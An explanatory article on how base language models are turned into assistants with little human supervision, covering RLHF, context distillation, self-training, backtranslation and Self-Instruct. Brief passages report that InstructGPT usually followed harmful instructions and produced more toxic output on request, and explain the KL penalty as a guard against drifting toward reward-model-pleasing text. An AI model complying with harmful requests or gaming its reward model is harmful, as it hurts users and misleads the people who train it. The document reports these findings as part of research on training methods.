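# Bootstrapping assistant behavior from minimal human supervision

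## How a language model becomes an assistant, and where human labor enters

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it web pages, and it can then continue almost any document. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude also has to answer the user's question, stop when the answer is complete, and decline some requests. Training a model to do this has usually taken a lot of paid human work, in which people write sample requests and good answers and compare answers that the model produced. Since 2022, several research groups have instead had a model write most of this material itself, starting from a small amount of human-written text. This is called bootstrapping, and how well it works depends a good deal on what the model can do before anyone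 trains it to be helpful.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has had only this first stage of training, called pretraining. It is trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which may not be correct or useful. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of good textbooks, which sometimes print a wrong answer after a question and then explain the mistake. They found passages of flawed reasoning, printed as demonstrations, in a public pretraining corpus. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer and an explanation of the error has met its training objective.

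GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI published in 2020, often failed more obviously. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It wrote three more story assignments, which is a sensible continuation because writing assignments often come in lists. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. They chose these prompts to illustrate such failures. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so it often had the ability but did not use it reliably.

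A base model may also keep writing after it has answered, because it has no special token for the end of its turn. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. To work around this, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which tests base models as agents, wraps each model in a small program that gives it instructions for calling a software tool and treats any reply without such a call as final. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, six of the eight base models scored zero without the wrapper.

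A base model also has no fixed role in a conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses this by giving a base model a chat transcript that ends just after the user label, so that the model writes the user's next message.

### Instruction tuning

The standard first remedy is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Developers join each pair into one sequence, with special markers showing where the user's text ends and the assistant's begins. They then train the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but count only its errors on the response. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss as

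$$L = -\sum_{j\,:\,t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $Y$ is the set of tokens that belong to the response. The instruction still informs every prediction, but the model gets no practice in writing instructions, only in answering them. An end-of-text marker closes each response, so the model also learns when to stop.

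Chan and colleagues point out that in this data, the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful answer, whereas in pretraining text anything may follow a question. The marker therefore becomes a reliable sign that a good answer comes next. Someone or something has to write those answers, and in the classic recipe people did.

### InstructGPT and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a second kind of human judgment, in which people choose between responses. Its best-known early use on a general assistant is InstructGPT, a series of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3 with about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers.

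People had to write prompts before training could start. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions because it did not follow them well, so OpenAI had few to collect. Labelers instead made up tasks, wrote instructions with several example queries and answers, and wrote prompts for uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first model on this material and put it online, and from then on customers supplied most of the new prompts.

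The pipeline proper has three steps:

1. **People write answers.** Labelers wrote a model response to each of roughly 13,000 prompts, most of which labelers had also written. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which is instruction tuning as described above.
2. **People compare answers.** For some 33,000 prompts the model produced between four and nine responses, and a labeler ranked them. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
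3. **The reward model stands in for people.** The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model to score higher. Nobody labeled anything at this stage.

The reward model's loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r_\theta$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one response. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

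In the last step the model maximizes not the bare score but

$$r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the model in training, $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model from step one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the step-one model. Without it, training could drift toward text that happens to please the reward model and nobody else.

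The researchers also wrote the guidelines that told labelers what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, and they settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Even so, labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In some bootstrapping methods, people still write the rules but give them directly to the model, which eliminates most of the other human work.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the additional training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, human answers mostly show the model which of its many possible behaviors to produce, and it is plausible that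 a few answers would be enough. But it would still have to be tested whether the model could write the remaining examples well enough to learn from them.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert divides into instruction tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

### Getting the behavior without the labels

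The easiest way to make a base model act like an assistant is to give it in-context examples, which are worked examples placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 of them, without changing the model's weights. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the idea to general conversation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Two of them wrote 14 fictional dialogues between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed these before each new conversation. This was enough to get assistant-like behavior from base models of up to 52 billion parameters. In OpenAI's tests, however, labelers preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with the full pipeline, to GPT-3 with a well-chosen set of examples 71% of the time.

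A long prompt also takes up room in the model's limited context and costs computation at every reply. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to answer without the prompt as it answered with it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

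Context distillation differs from training on the prompt itself. In their example, a model given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training it on a document containing those numbers makes it assign higher probability to such documents, but doesn't make it likely to start its next reply with 64. Context distillation aims to preserve that prediction without the prompt. In their tests, it nearly matched prompting, with people preferring the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Other researchers developed versions of the method independently, according to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), which extends it beyond a single fixed prompt.

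Context distillation has the same basic steps as the larger pipelines. People supply a small amount of seed data, here 14 dialogues. With the seed data in its prompt, the model generates a much larger set of training data, and the same model then trains on this self-generated data. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, using GPT-3 to turn 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions with answers.

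### Whose outputs the model learns from

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which is usually stronger or already an assistant. It can look like self-generation, because both can turn a few seed tasks into tens of thousands of examples without new human labeling. But if the model generating the examples was trained with RLHF, its answers reflect the human demonstrations and rankings used in that training, so the new project still relies on human labels that someone else paid for.

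A 2023 comparison of instruction datasets by Wang, Ivison and colleagues lists the Self-Instruct data as the work of "vanilla" GPT-3, a base model. The data for Alpaca, a popular assistant that year, came from text-davinci-003, a later model in the InstructGPT line. Both datasets grew from machine-written instructions, but only Self-Instruct, which trained GPT-3 on its own text, is evidence that a base model can learn assistant behavior without an assistant to copy. Alpaca is instead evidence that assistant behavior is cheap to copy once it exists.

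A method's name doesn't help much in telling the cases apart. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement so that it may include teacher models and reward models, as long as the loop runs without continuing human supervision. That definition is reasonable for studying automation, but it doesn't identify where the behavior came from. To find that out, one has to check whether human answers or preferences went into the training of every model that writes, filters or scores the training data.

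Recent base models may have picked up some assistant behavior during pretraining, because web text now contains a great deal of assistant output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that such text cannot be ruled out in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, the two base models that managed tool calls without a wrapper both belonged to the recent Qwen3.5 family. An obvious explanation is that their pretraining data contained text in that format, though the result alone does not establish this. Experiments on GPT-3 are therefore easier to interpret than similar experiments on a base model from 2026.

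### What to ask of the resulting assistant

Evaluating any of these pipelines requires knowing how much human input it removes, after counting the seed data, the written rules and the human input already built into any other models it uses. It also requires knowing how good and safe the resulting assistant is compared with one trained on human feedback.

Most of the evidence on quality comes from judge models, language models that grade or compare responses in place of people. The usual result is a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge rates a model's response above that of a fixed reference model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval as a set of 805 instructions. The judge, a version of GPT-4, gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50%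 means level with the reference. The reference has changed over time from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo, and 50% against one is a very different result from 50% against the other. Since judges tend to rate long answers higher, a length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *SP^2DPO* (2026) still reports both the original and the length-controlled win rates.

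MT-Bench tests conversation over two turns. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 usually scores each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. They also note that language models used as judges have often been trained with RLHF, so human preferences also affect the evaluation.

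Neither benchmark is a good measure of safety. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists safety assessment as an unsuitable use of MT-Bench because it does not test for harmful outputs, and the prompts that AlpacaEval takes from Anthropic come from a test of helpfulness. Human feedback does not guarantee safety either. OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, and the finished InstructGPT usually followed even harmful instructions. When prompted to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

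## Earlier methods: self-training and backtranslation before chat assistants

Researchers trained models on machine-generated data long before chat assistants existed. Where labels were expensive and raw data was easy to get, they combined a small labeled set with a much larger unlabeled one, an approach called semi-supervised learning. In self-training, a model labels new inputs and then trains on its own labels. In backtranslation, which comes from machine translation, people supply the outputs and a model generates the inputs. How much the model's mistakes matter depends heavily on whether it generates the inputs or the outputs.

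### Self-training from a few seed words

An early and unusually clear case dates from 1995, when Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, built a program that tells apart the senses of ambiguous words. For *plant*, which can mean a living thing or a factory, he proceeded as follows:

1. He collected 7,538 occurrences of the word, each with its surrounding text.
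2. He chose one seed word per sense, *life* and *manufacturing*, and labeled the occurrences that had a seed word nearby. This gave 82 living plants and 106 factories, and left 98% of the occurrences unlabeled.
3. He trained a classifier on the labeled examples. It ranks clues, mostly nearby words, by $\log \frac{P(\text{sense A} \mid \text{clue})}{P(\text{sense B} \mid \text{clue})}$ and decides each case by the single strongest clue present.
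4. He ran the classifier on all the occurrences, kept the labels whose probability exceeded a threshold, and retrained on the larger set. He repeated this until the set stopped changing.

The method can expand beyond its seed words because clues often appear in the same sentences. Sentences about plant *life* often mention animals, so *animal* becomes a clue, which lets the method add sentences that contain neither seed word. By the end, phrases such as *plant growth* had replaced the seeds at the top of the list.

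Errors can spread in the same way. Yarowsky therefore relabeled everything in each round and returned any example whose probability fell below the threshold to the unlabeled pool. Some wrong clues still persisted, so he widened the window of surrounding text and randomly varied the threshold to remove them. A word also nearly always keeps one sense within a document (99.8% of the time in his hand-labeled data), so the majority label in a document could override a doubtful one.

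Across twelve words, two seeds per word gave an average accuracy of 90.6%. Seeds taken from dictionary definitions gave 94.8%, and adding the document rule in every round raised this to 96.5%. The same kind of classifier, trained on hand labels without the document rule, reached 96.1%. The choice of seeds could matter a lot. For *sake* (benefit or drink), two seeds gave 59.6% and dictionary seeds gave 95.8%, while always guessing the more frequent meaning gave 82.8%.

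### Why a model can learn from its own labels

Self-training later worked at a far larger scale on images. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a "teacher" on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, and used it to label images from a collection of 300 million. They dropped images that a classifier labeled with confidence of 0.3 or lower and balanced the number per category, which left 81 million distinct images. They then trained a larger "student" on the real and machine-made labels together and used it as the teacher for the next round. Accuracy was 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, compared with 85.5% for the same architecture trained on the labeled images alone.

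It isn't obvious why this should work at all. If a model trains on outputs drawn from its own distribution, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_U(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta^*$ are the weights that produced the labels. This loss is already at its minimum when $\theta = \theta^*$, so the gradient there is zero and a student that starts as a copy of its teacher should not move. Xie and colleagues got around this by making the student's job harder. The teacher saw clean images, while the student had to reproduce its labels from distorted ones, with parts of its network randomly switched off. In a test on a smaller model, self-training raised accuracy from 84.0% to 85.1% with this noise, but only to 84.3% without it.

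He, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation*, found much the same for text. They trained an English-German translation model on 100,000 sentence pairs, had it translate 3.8 million more English sentences, trained on those translations, and then trained on the real pairs again. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference. One round of self-training raised the score from 15.6 to 17.5. Most of the gain came from dropout, which randomly switches off network units during training. Without dropout, the score was 16.3. When they also deleted, masked and shuffled words in the English input, the score rose to 19.3.

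Their explanation is that noise forces the model to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which tends to correct a wrong answer when the answers to similar inputs are right. They checked this on a toy task, adding two numbers between 0 and 99 after only 250 training examples. The average error fell from 7.6 to 6.2 with self-training and to 4.5 with noisy self-training. The smoothing can also spoil a right answer when the answers to similar inputs are wrong, so the final pass over real pairs is important.

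### Backtranslation

Translation models learn from sentences paired with their translations. These pairs are scarce, but single sentences in the target language are plentiful. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) made pairs from single sentences. To improve an English-to-German system, they trained a German-to-English system on the existing pairs and used it to translate 3.6 million German news sentences into English. They mixed the resulting pairs with 4.2 million human-translated ones and trained the English-to-German system on both. In the added pairs, the English was machine-translated and sometimes wrong, but people had written all of the German.

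Backtranslation improved single English-to-German models by 2.8 to 2.9 BLEU and German-to-English models by 3.6 to 3.7. The average gain for Turkish to English was 2.7, with only 320,000 real sentence pairs available. Pairing the German sentences with an empty placeholder instead gained only 0.4 to 0.5, and with too many such examples, the network stopped using the source sentence. Even a poor source sentence is therefore much better than none, because it trains the model to keep using its input.

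### Which side of a pair may be noisy

Sennrich and colleagues expected backtranslation to tolerate machine errors better than self-training does, because the training loss counts only errors in the output. A translation model minimizes $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output, and instruction tuning uses the same loss with the response as $y$. If a machine wrote $x$ badly and a person wrote $y$, every update still makes a human-written sentence more likely. The model isn't trained to produce the bad input, and in use it will receive real inputs. The only harm is that it may learn a weaker or slightly wrong connection between input and output. If a machine wrote $y$ badly instead, every update makes a bad output more likely in response to the kind of input that users will send.

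Their own results fit this. They backtranslated the same German text with three systems, the best of which scored 6 BLEU higher than the worst. The final systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 BLEU.

*Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) directly compares backtranslation with forward translation, another name for self-training, in which the machine translates real source sentences and its translations serve as the outputs. The paper varies the quality of the system that produces the synthetic half of each sentence pair.

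| Task | Machine-made side | Generator BLEU, weaker and stronger | Gain in the final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian to English | input | 12 and 18 | 4.7 |
| Estonian to English | output | 15 and 17 | 3.2 |
| Finnish to English | input | 17 and 26 | 1.1 |
| Finnish to English | output | 17 and 23 | 2.0 |

The final system's quality depended more on the generator's quality when the machine wrote the outputs than when it wrote the inputs. Each BLEU point of generator quality made about twice as much difference for Estonian and nearly three times as much for Finnish. These ratios are rough because BLEU points are not equally hard to gain everywhere on the scale. But with the weaker Estonian generators, machine-made outputs left the final system about 2 BLEU below one trained on real pairs alone, while machine-made inputs still gave a slight improvement over that baseline.

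BLEU can also mislead about which method is better. In French-to-English tests, forward translation often scored higher on text that was originally French, yet people liked its output least. Four native English speakers rated its fluency on those sentences at 3.60 out of 5, against 4.05 for backtranslation, but their ratings of how well the meaning came across did not differ significantly. Training on real outputs, as backtranslation does, seems to have helped mainly with fluency.

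Too much noise in the inputs can hurt training. He and colleagues scrambled the English half of their 100,000 real pairs, kept the human German, and used the result for the first stage of training. The final score fell from 15.6 to 11.3. When they used the model's own translations as outputs instead, the same procedure gave 16.0. They suggest that with so few real pairs, a model already struggles to fit human translations and damaged inputs make this harder, while its own translations are simpler and easier to learn. The experiment also added no new German text, which is backtranslation's main contribution. The loss was smaller with some 5 million pairs. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) scrambled every English sentence and lost at most 2.5 BLEU.

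### Varied inputs, or labeled ones

Some kinds of imperfect input are more useful for training than others. Backtranslation systems originally used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, compared it with sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampling makes more mistakes, and one sampled sentence opened with a "Mr President" that was not in the German. But adding 24 million synthetic pairs to 5.2 million real ones raised average BLEU from 31.0 to 33.5 with sampling and only to 31.8 with beam search. Deliberately scrambling the beam search output worked about as well as sampling.

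Edunov and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the most probable translations are more regular than human text and the model learns little from them. Randomness helped only when the generator was decent. When they cut the real data to 80,000 pairs, beam search did better, probably because the translations were already so poor that extra randomness destroyed the little useful information they contained.

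Caswell and colleagues suspected a simpler cause: scrambled sentences look different from real ones, so the model can tell which inputs are synthetic and avoid reproducing their quirks when it translates real text. To test this, they left the backtranslated sentences intact and put a special tag token in front of each. On English to German, average BLEU was 33.1 with plain backtranslation, 34.7 with scrambling and 34.8 with tags. Combining scrambling and tags was no better. They then scrambled the real inputs as well, so that scrambling no longer distinguished synthetic inputs from real ones, and found that adding a tag raised the score from 32.1 to 33.5. This is fairly strong evidence that much of the benefit of scrambling came from marking the data as synthetic, but they did not test whether the same holds for sampling.

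On English to French, plain backtranslation lowered the score from 32.8 to 29.2, while backtranslation with tags raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each experiment once, without tuning, so the exact differences may not replicate. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large multilingual translation project, also found tags useful, and its results suggest that using a separate tag for each kind of synthetic data helps further.

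The tag's meaning to the model is less certain. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) treats it as a rough marker that the target sentence is original writing, since the target side of backtranslated data was written in that language, while the target side of ordinary parallel text is often itself a translation. Under either interpretation, the tag lets a model learn from both kinds of data without blending them, and users leave the tag off to get the better kind of output.

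### What carries over to assistants

The most useful lesson for assistants is to keep human text on the output side where possible. Humpback, the best-known instruction backtranslation pipeline, does this by having a model write the instructions that existing web text might answer. An assistant pipeline has to select its outputs in a way that Sennrich and colleagues did not, because much web text would be a poor reply to any request, while any well-formed German sentence is a correct translation of something. When a model writes the responses too, the method is closer to self-training, and the model's errors will do the most harm in the responses.

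Tags are easy to carry over to assistants, since a line in the prompt can serve as one. But the evidence for them comes from synthetic inputs. Caswell and colleagues found that tagging made no real difference for forward translations, where the machine had written the output, so it is risky to assume that a tag protects an assistant from bad machine-written answers.

Confidence filters have worked less well for generating text than for labeling word senses or photographs. He et al. tried training first on only the most confident translations, and in their best setup this scored 21.6 BLEU, compared with 21.8 without a filter. Filtering did help when they mixed real and synthetic pairs in one training run (20.0 compared with 18.8), but that setup was worse overall.

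All of these methods also had a fixed task. Yarowsky's program chose between two senses of a word and a translation system only translates, so it was always clear what a correct label would be. An assistant has to handle requests that nobody listed in advance, and unlike the older methods, Self-Instruct had the model generate the tasks as well.

The older methods also had plenty of real inputs, which accounted for much of their improvement. When He and colleagues applied their noisy procedure to the 100,000 English sentences they already had, the gain was 0.4 BLEU. With 100,000 new sentences it was 1.0, and with 3.8 million it was 3.7. Instructions for an assistant were much scarcer, as OpenAI found when it began work on InstructGPT. If the model has to write the inputs too, they will cover only what it tends to produce when prompted, and any gaps will carry through to the assistant.

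The hardest thing to replace is a confidence score that tracks correctness. Yarowsky's probabilities came from counts of clues for two possible answers, and he could check them against the rest of the document. A language model's probability for a long answer mostly reflects how typical the wording is. A request has many good answers, each with a low probability, and a common misconception in familiar phrasing can score higher than any of them. Even a well-calibrated probability of the next words would not measure whether the answer is true or helpful.

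## Self-Instruct: GPT-3 trained on its own instructions

In Self-Instruct, a base model writes the requests and answers that it trains on. Wang and colleagues built the method around GPT-3, which they used through OpenAI's paid API. Each task in their data has an instruction, an output and often an input. For example, a request to sort a list needs the list as input, while a request for an essay on school safety needs no input.

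### From a seed task to a training example

The process starts from 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates wrote without reference to existing datasets. Each has one instruction and one worked example. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short fixed list. One of these is to decide whether a document supports a claim. In its example, the document is a news report in which economists expect only a modest correction in the US housing market, the claim is that the market will soon crash, and the answer is "Unsupport". This seed can guide GPT-3 at three points in a round.

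GPT-3 first writes new instructions. The prompt asks for a series of tasks, lists eight instructions as Tasks 1 to 8, and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list, as a base model would, and the program stops it when it reaches Task 16, so each call gives at most seven new instructions. Six of the eight examples are human-written seeds, and the other two are instructions that GPT-3 wrote earlier, which add variety. Fixing the number of seeds ensures that every prompt includes human writing. If the program had drawn all eight examples at random from the final pool, nearly every prompt would have had only machine-written ones. At seven instructions per call, the final dataset took at least 7,400 calls, so the average seed appeared in more than 250 prompts.

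If the housing seed is one of the eight, only its instruction appears at this point. GPT-3 wrote instructions such as "Find out if the given text is in favor of or against abortion."

GPT-3 then identifies whether the new instruction is a classification task. The prompt shows 31 seed instructions, 12 of them classification tasks, all labeled correctly with "Yes" or "No". It includes the housing seed, labeled "Yes", and GPT-3 labels the abortion task "Yes" too.

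This decides how GPT-3 fills in the rest of the example. For most tasks it works input-first. After seeing complete examples of other tasks, it writes an input for the new one and then the output. On classification tasks this produced unbalanced labels. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, and a model trained on those could learn to call everything correct. For classification tasks GPT-3 therefore works output-first, writing the possible labels and then an input to fit each one. The housing seed appears in this prompt in full, with its label before its document. For the abortion task GPT-3 wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a statement that women should have the right to choose. In backtranslation the model also writes an input to suit a given output, but here it writes the output too. This only partly fixed the imbalance, and Wang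 and colleagues still list unbalanced labels among the method's problems.

The last step is filtering. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already there is below 0.7. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced this measure for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. It uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, then precision is $P = \ell/m$, recall is $R = \ell/n$, and the score combines them:

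$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

One seed instruction is "Rank these countries by their population." The filter rejects a new instruction to "rank these cities by their population" because it shares five of its six words with the seed and scores 10/12, or 0.83. It keeps "Rank these cities by their size," which shares four words and scores 0.67, although the task is almost the same. Because the filter compares wording, it can miss a repeated task that is phrased differently. The abortion instruction shares only *the*, *in* and *or* with the housing seed and scores 0.21 against it.

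Simple rules also reject instructions that mention images or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process, and instructions that are very long or very short. They remove duplicates, outputs that merely repeat the input, and examples that give the same input different outputs. None of the filters checks whether an answer is correct.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining examples for two passes. They varied the prompt layout, such as by including or omitting the label "Task:", so that the model would not depend on one format. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338.

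As in context distillation, GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt when it wrote the data but not during training. It answers much worse without them, so training it even on its own unaltered output can improve it.

### What GPT-3 wrote

The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, each consisting of an input (possibly empty) and its output. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks, compared with 14% of the seeds. Outputs averaged only 18.9 words, so the dataset contains about 1.6 million words of output.

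GPT-3 generated fairly varied instructions. Wang and colleagues looked for a main verb and its object in each one and found this structure in about half. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the dataset. The instructions included requests for a letter from the perspective of a cat, code to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, and a description of a favorite video game using only verbs.

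To check quality, one of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen instructions, each with one instance. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/200}$.

| Question | Yes | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% | 88–96% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% | 73–85% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% | 51–65% |
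| Are all parts valid? | 54% | 47–61% |

If the sample is representative, about 28,300 of the 52,445 instructions have a fully valid example, with a plausible range of roughly 24,700 to 31,900. At the same rate, about 38,000 of the 82,439 instances would be flawed in some way. That figure is less certain because the audit checked only one instance per instruction, and instructions with several instances may be better or worse than average.

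Of all the examples, 46% had some fault and 42% had a bad output, so most of the faulty examples had bad outputs. GPT-3 was much better at generating tasks than at doing them. When asked "What is your salary?", it replied with Python code that returns a stored salary. It also explained how to buy a car anonymously with bitcoin, but its method had the seller sign the buyer's transaction, which would not work.

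The sampling error does not account for the auditor's judgment, which looks lenient in places. For example, Wang and colleagues list as fully valid some directions for tying shoelaces that involve wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end. A stricter reader would probably have judged fewer than 58% of the outputs correct.

### How well the trained model followed instructions

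The researchers first tested the model on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks with written definitions. The test set has 119 tasks with 100 instances each, and the model saw only the definition and the input. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time comparing the model's answer with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9, while OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model, scored 40.8.

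Much of that 33-point gain probably came from learning to stop. GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant and repetitive text without ending its answer, and ROUGE-L penalizes this heavily. If the correct answer is "Yes" and a model writes "Yes" followed by 50 other words, it scores 2/52, or about 4 out of 100. T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 6.8, which also suggests that GPT-3's score was a poor measure of its ability.

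SuperNI consists mainly of research tasks and leans toward classification. For a more practical test, the researchers wrote 252 new instructions that users might send, on topics such as email, social media and programming. Two of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The top rating was for a satisfying answer, and the next was for an acceptable one with minor flaws. They agreed fairly well on whether an answer was at least acceptable (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

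| Model | SuperNI score | Acceptable or better | Top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 37.9 | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-3 trained on SuperNI data | 49.5 | 41% | 29% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct and SuperNI data | 51.6 | 54% | 33% |
| text-davinci-001 | 40.8 | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | not tested | 88% | 76% |

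Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about 50,000 instances each from T0 and SuperNI, whose research tasks have human-written instructions. On user requests, GPT-3 did much better when trained on its own noisy data than on either of these sets. Few research datasets would prepare a model for a request such as writing a cover letter. Adding the SuperNI data to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score by 12 points but lowered the share of acceptable answers by 10 points, so variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than accuracy for these requests.

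In the paper's headline comparison, GPT-3 trained with Self-Instruct came within 5 points of text-davinci-001, a gap of 12 answers out of 252. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the models could be equal or more than 10 points apart. The comparison is with instruction tuning on human demonstrations alone, because text-davinci-001 had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage. The gap with text-davinci-003, which had more data and training, was 24 points. Wang, Ivison and colleagues later trained LLaMA, Meta's open base model, on the Self-Instruct dataset and compared the dataset with newer ones.

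Overlap between the seeds and the tests explains little of the result. The average seed had a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.21 to its closest SuperNI instruction and 0.34 to its closest user instruction. Only one instruction, "answer the following question", was identical, and the questions that followed it were different.

### Why training on flawed answers helped

Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the 175 seed tasks alone raised the share of its answers to the user instructions that got the top rating from zero to 31.0%. Larger samples of the generated data gave 36.9% and 43.7%, and the full dataset gave 44.4%. Improvement had almost stopped by about 16,000 instructions, and on SuperNI it stopped at a few hundred. The human-written seeds alone were therefore enough for about 70% of the total gain in top-rated answers. The generated data added another 13 percentage points, which is more than sampling error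 is likely to explain.

So few examples can teach GPT-3 to treat the prompt as a request, answer in a suitable form and then stop, but they cannot have taught it much about the world. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that models learn to follow instructions even when they train on responses alone. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes earlier evidence that instruction tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model.

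A flawed example can still teach format, and Wang and colleagues found that most of the faulty outputs were in the correct format or partly correct. Nearly all the examples share the same basic pattern of request, answer and stop, while their errors vary, so training reinforces the pattern much more consistently than any particular mistake. And since GPT-3 wrote the wrong answers itself, they mostly repeat errors it was already prone to make.

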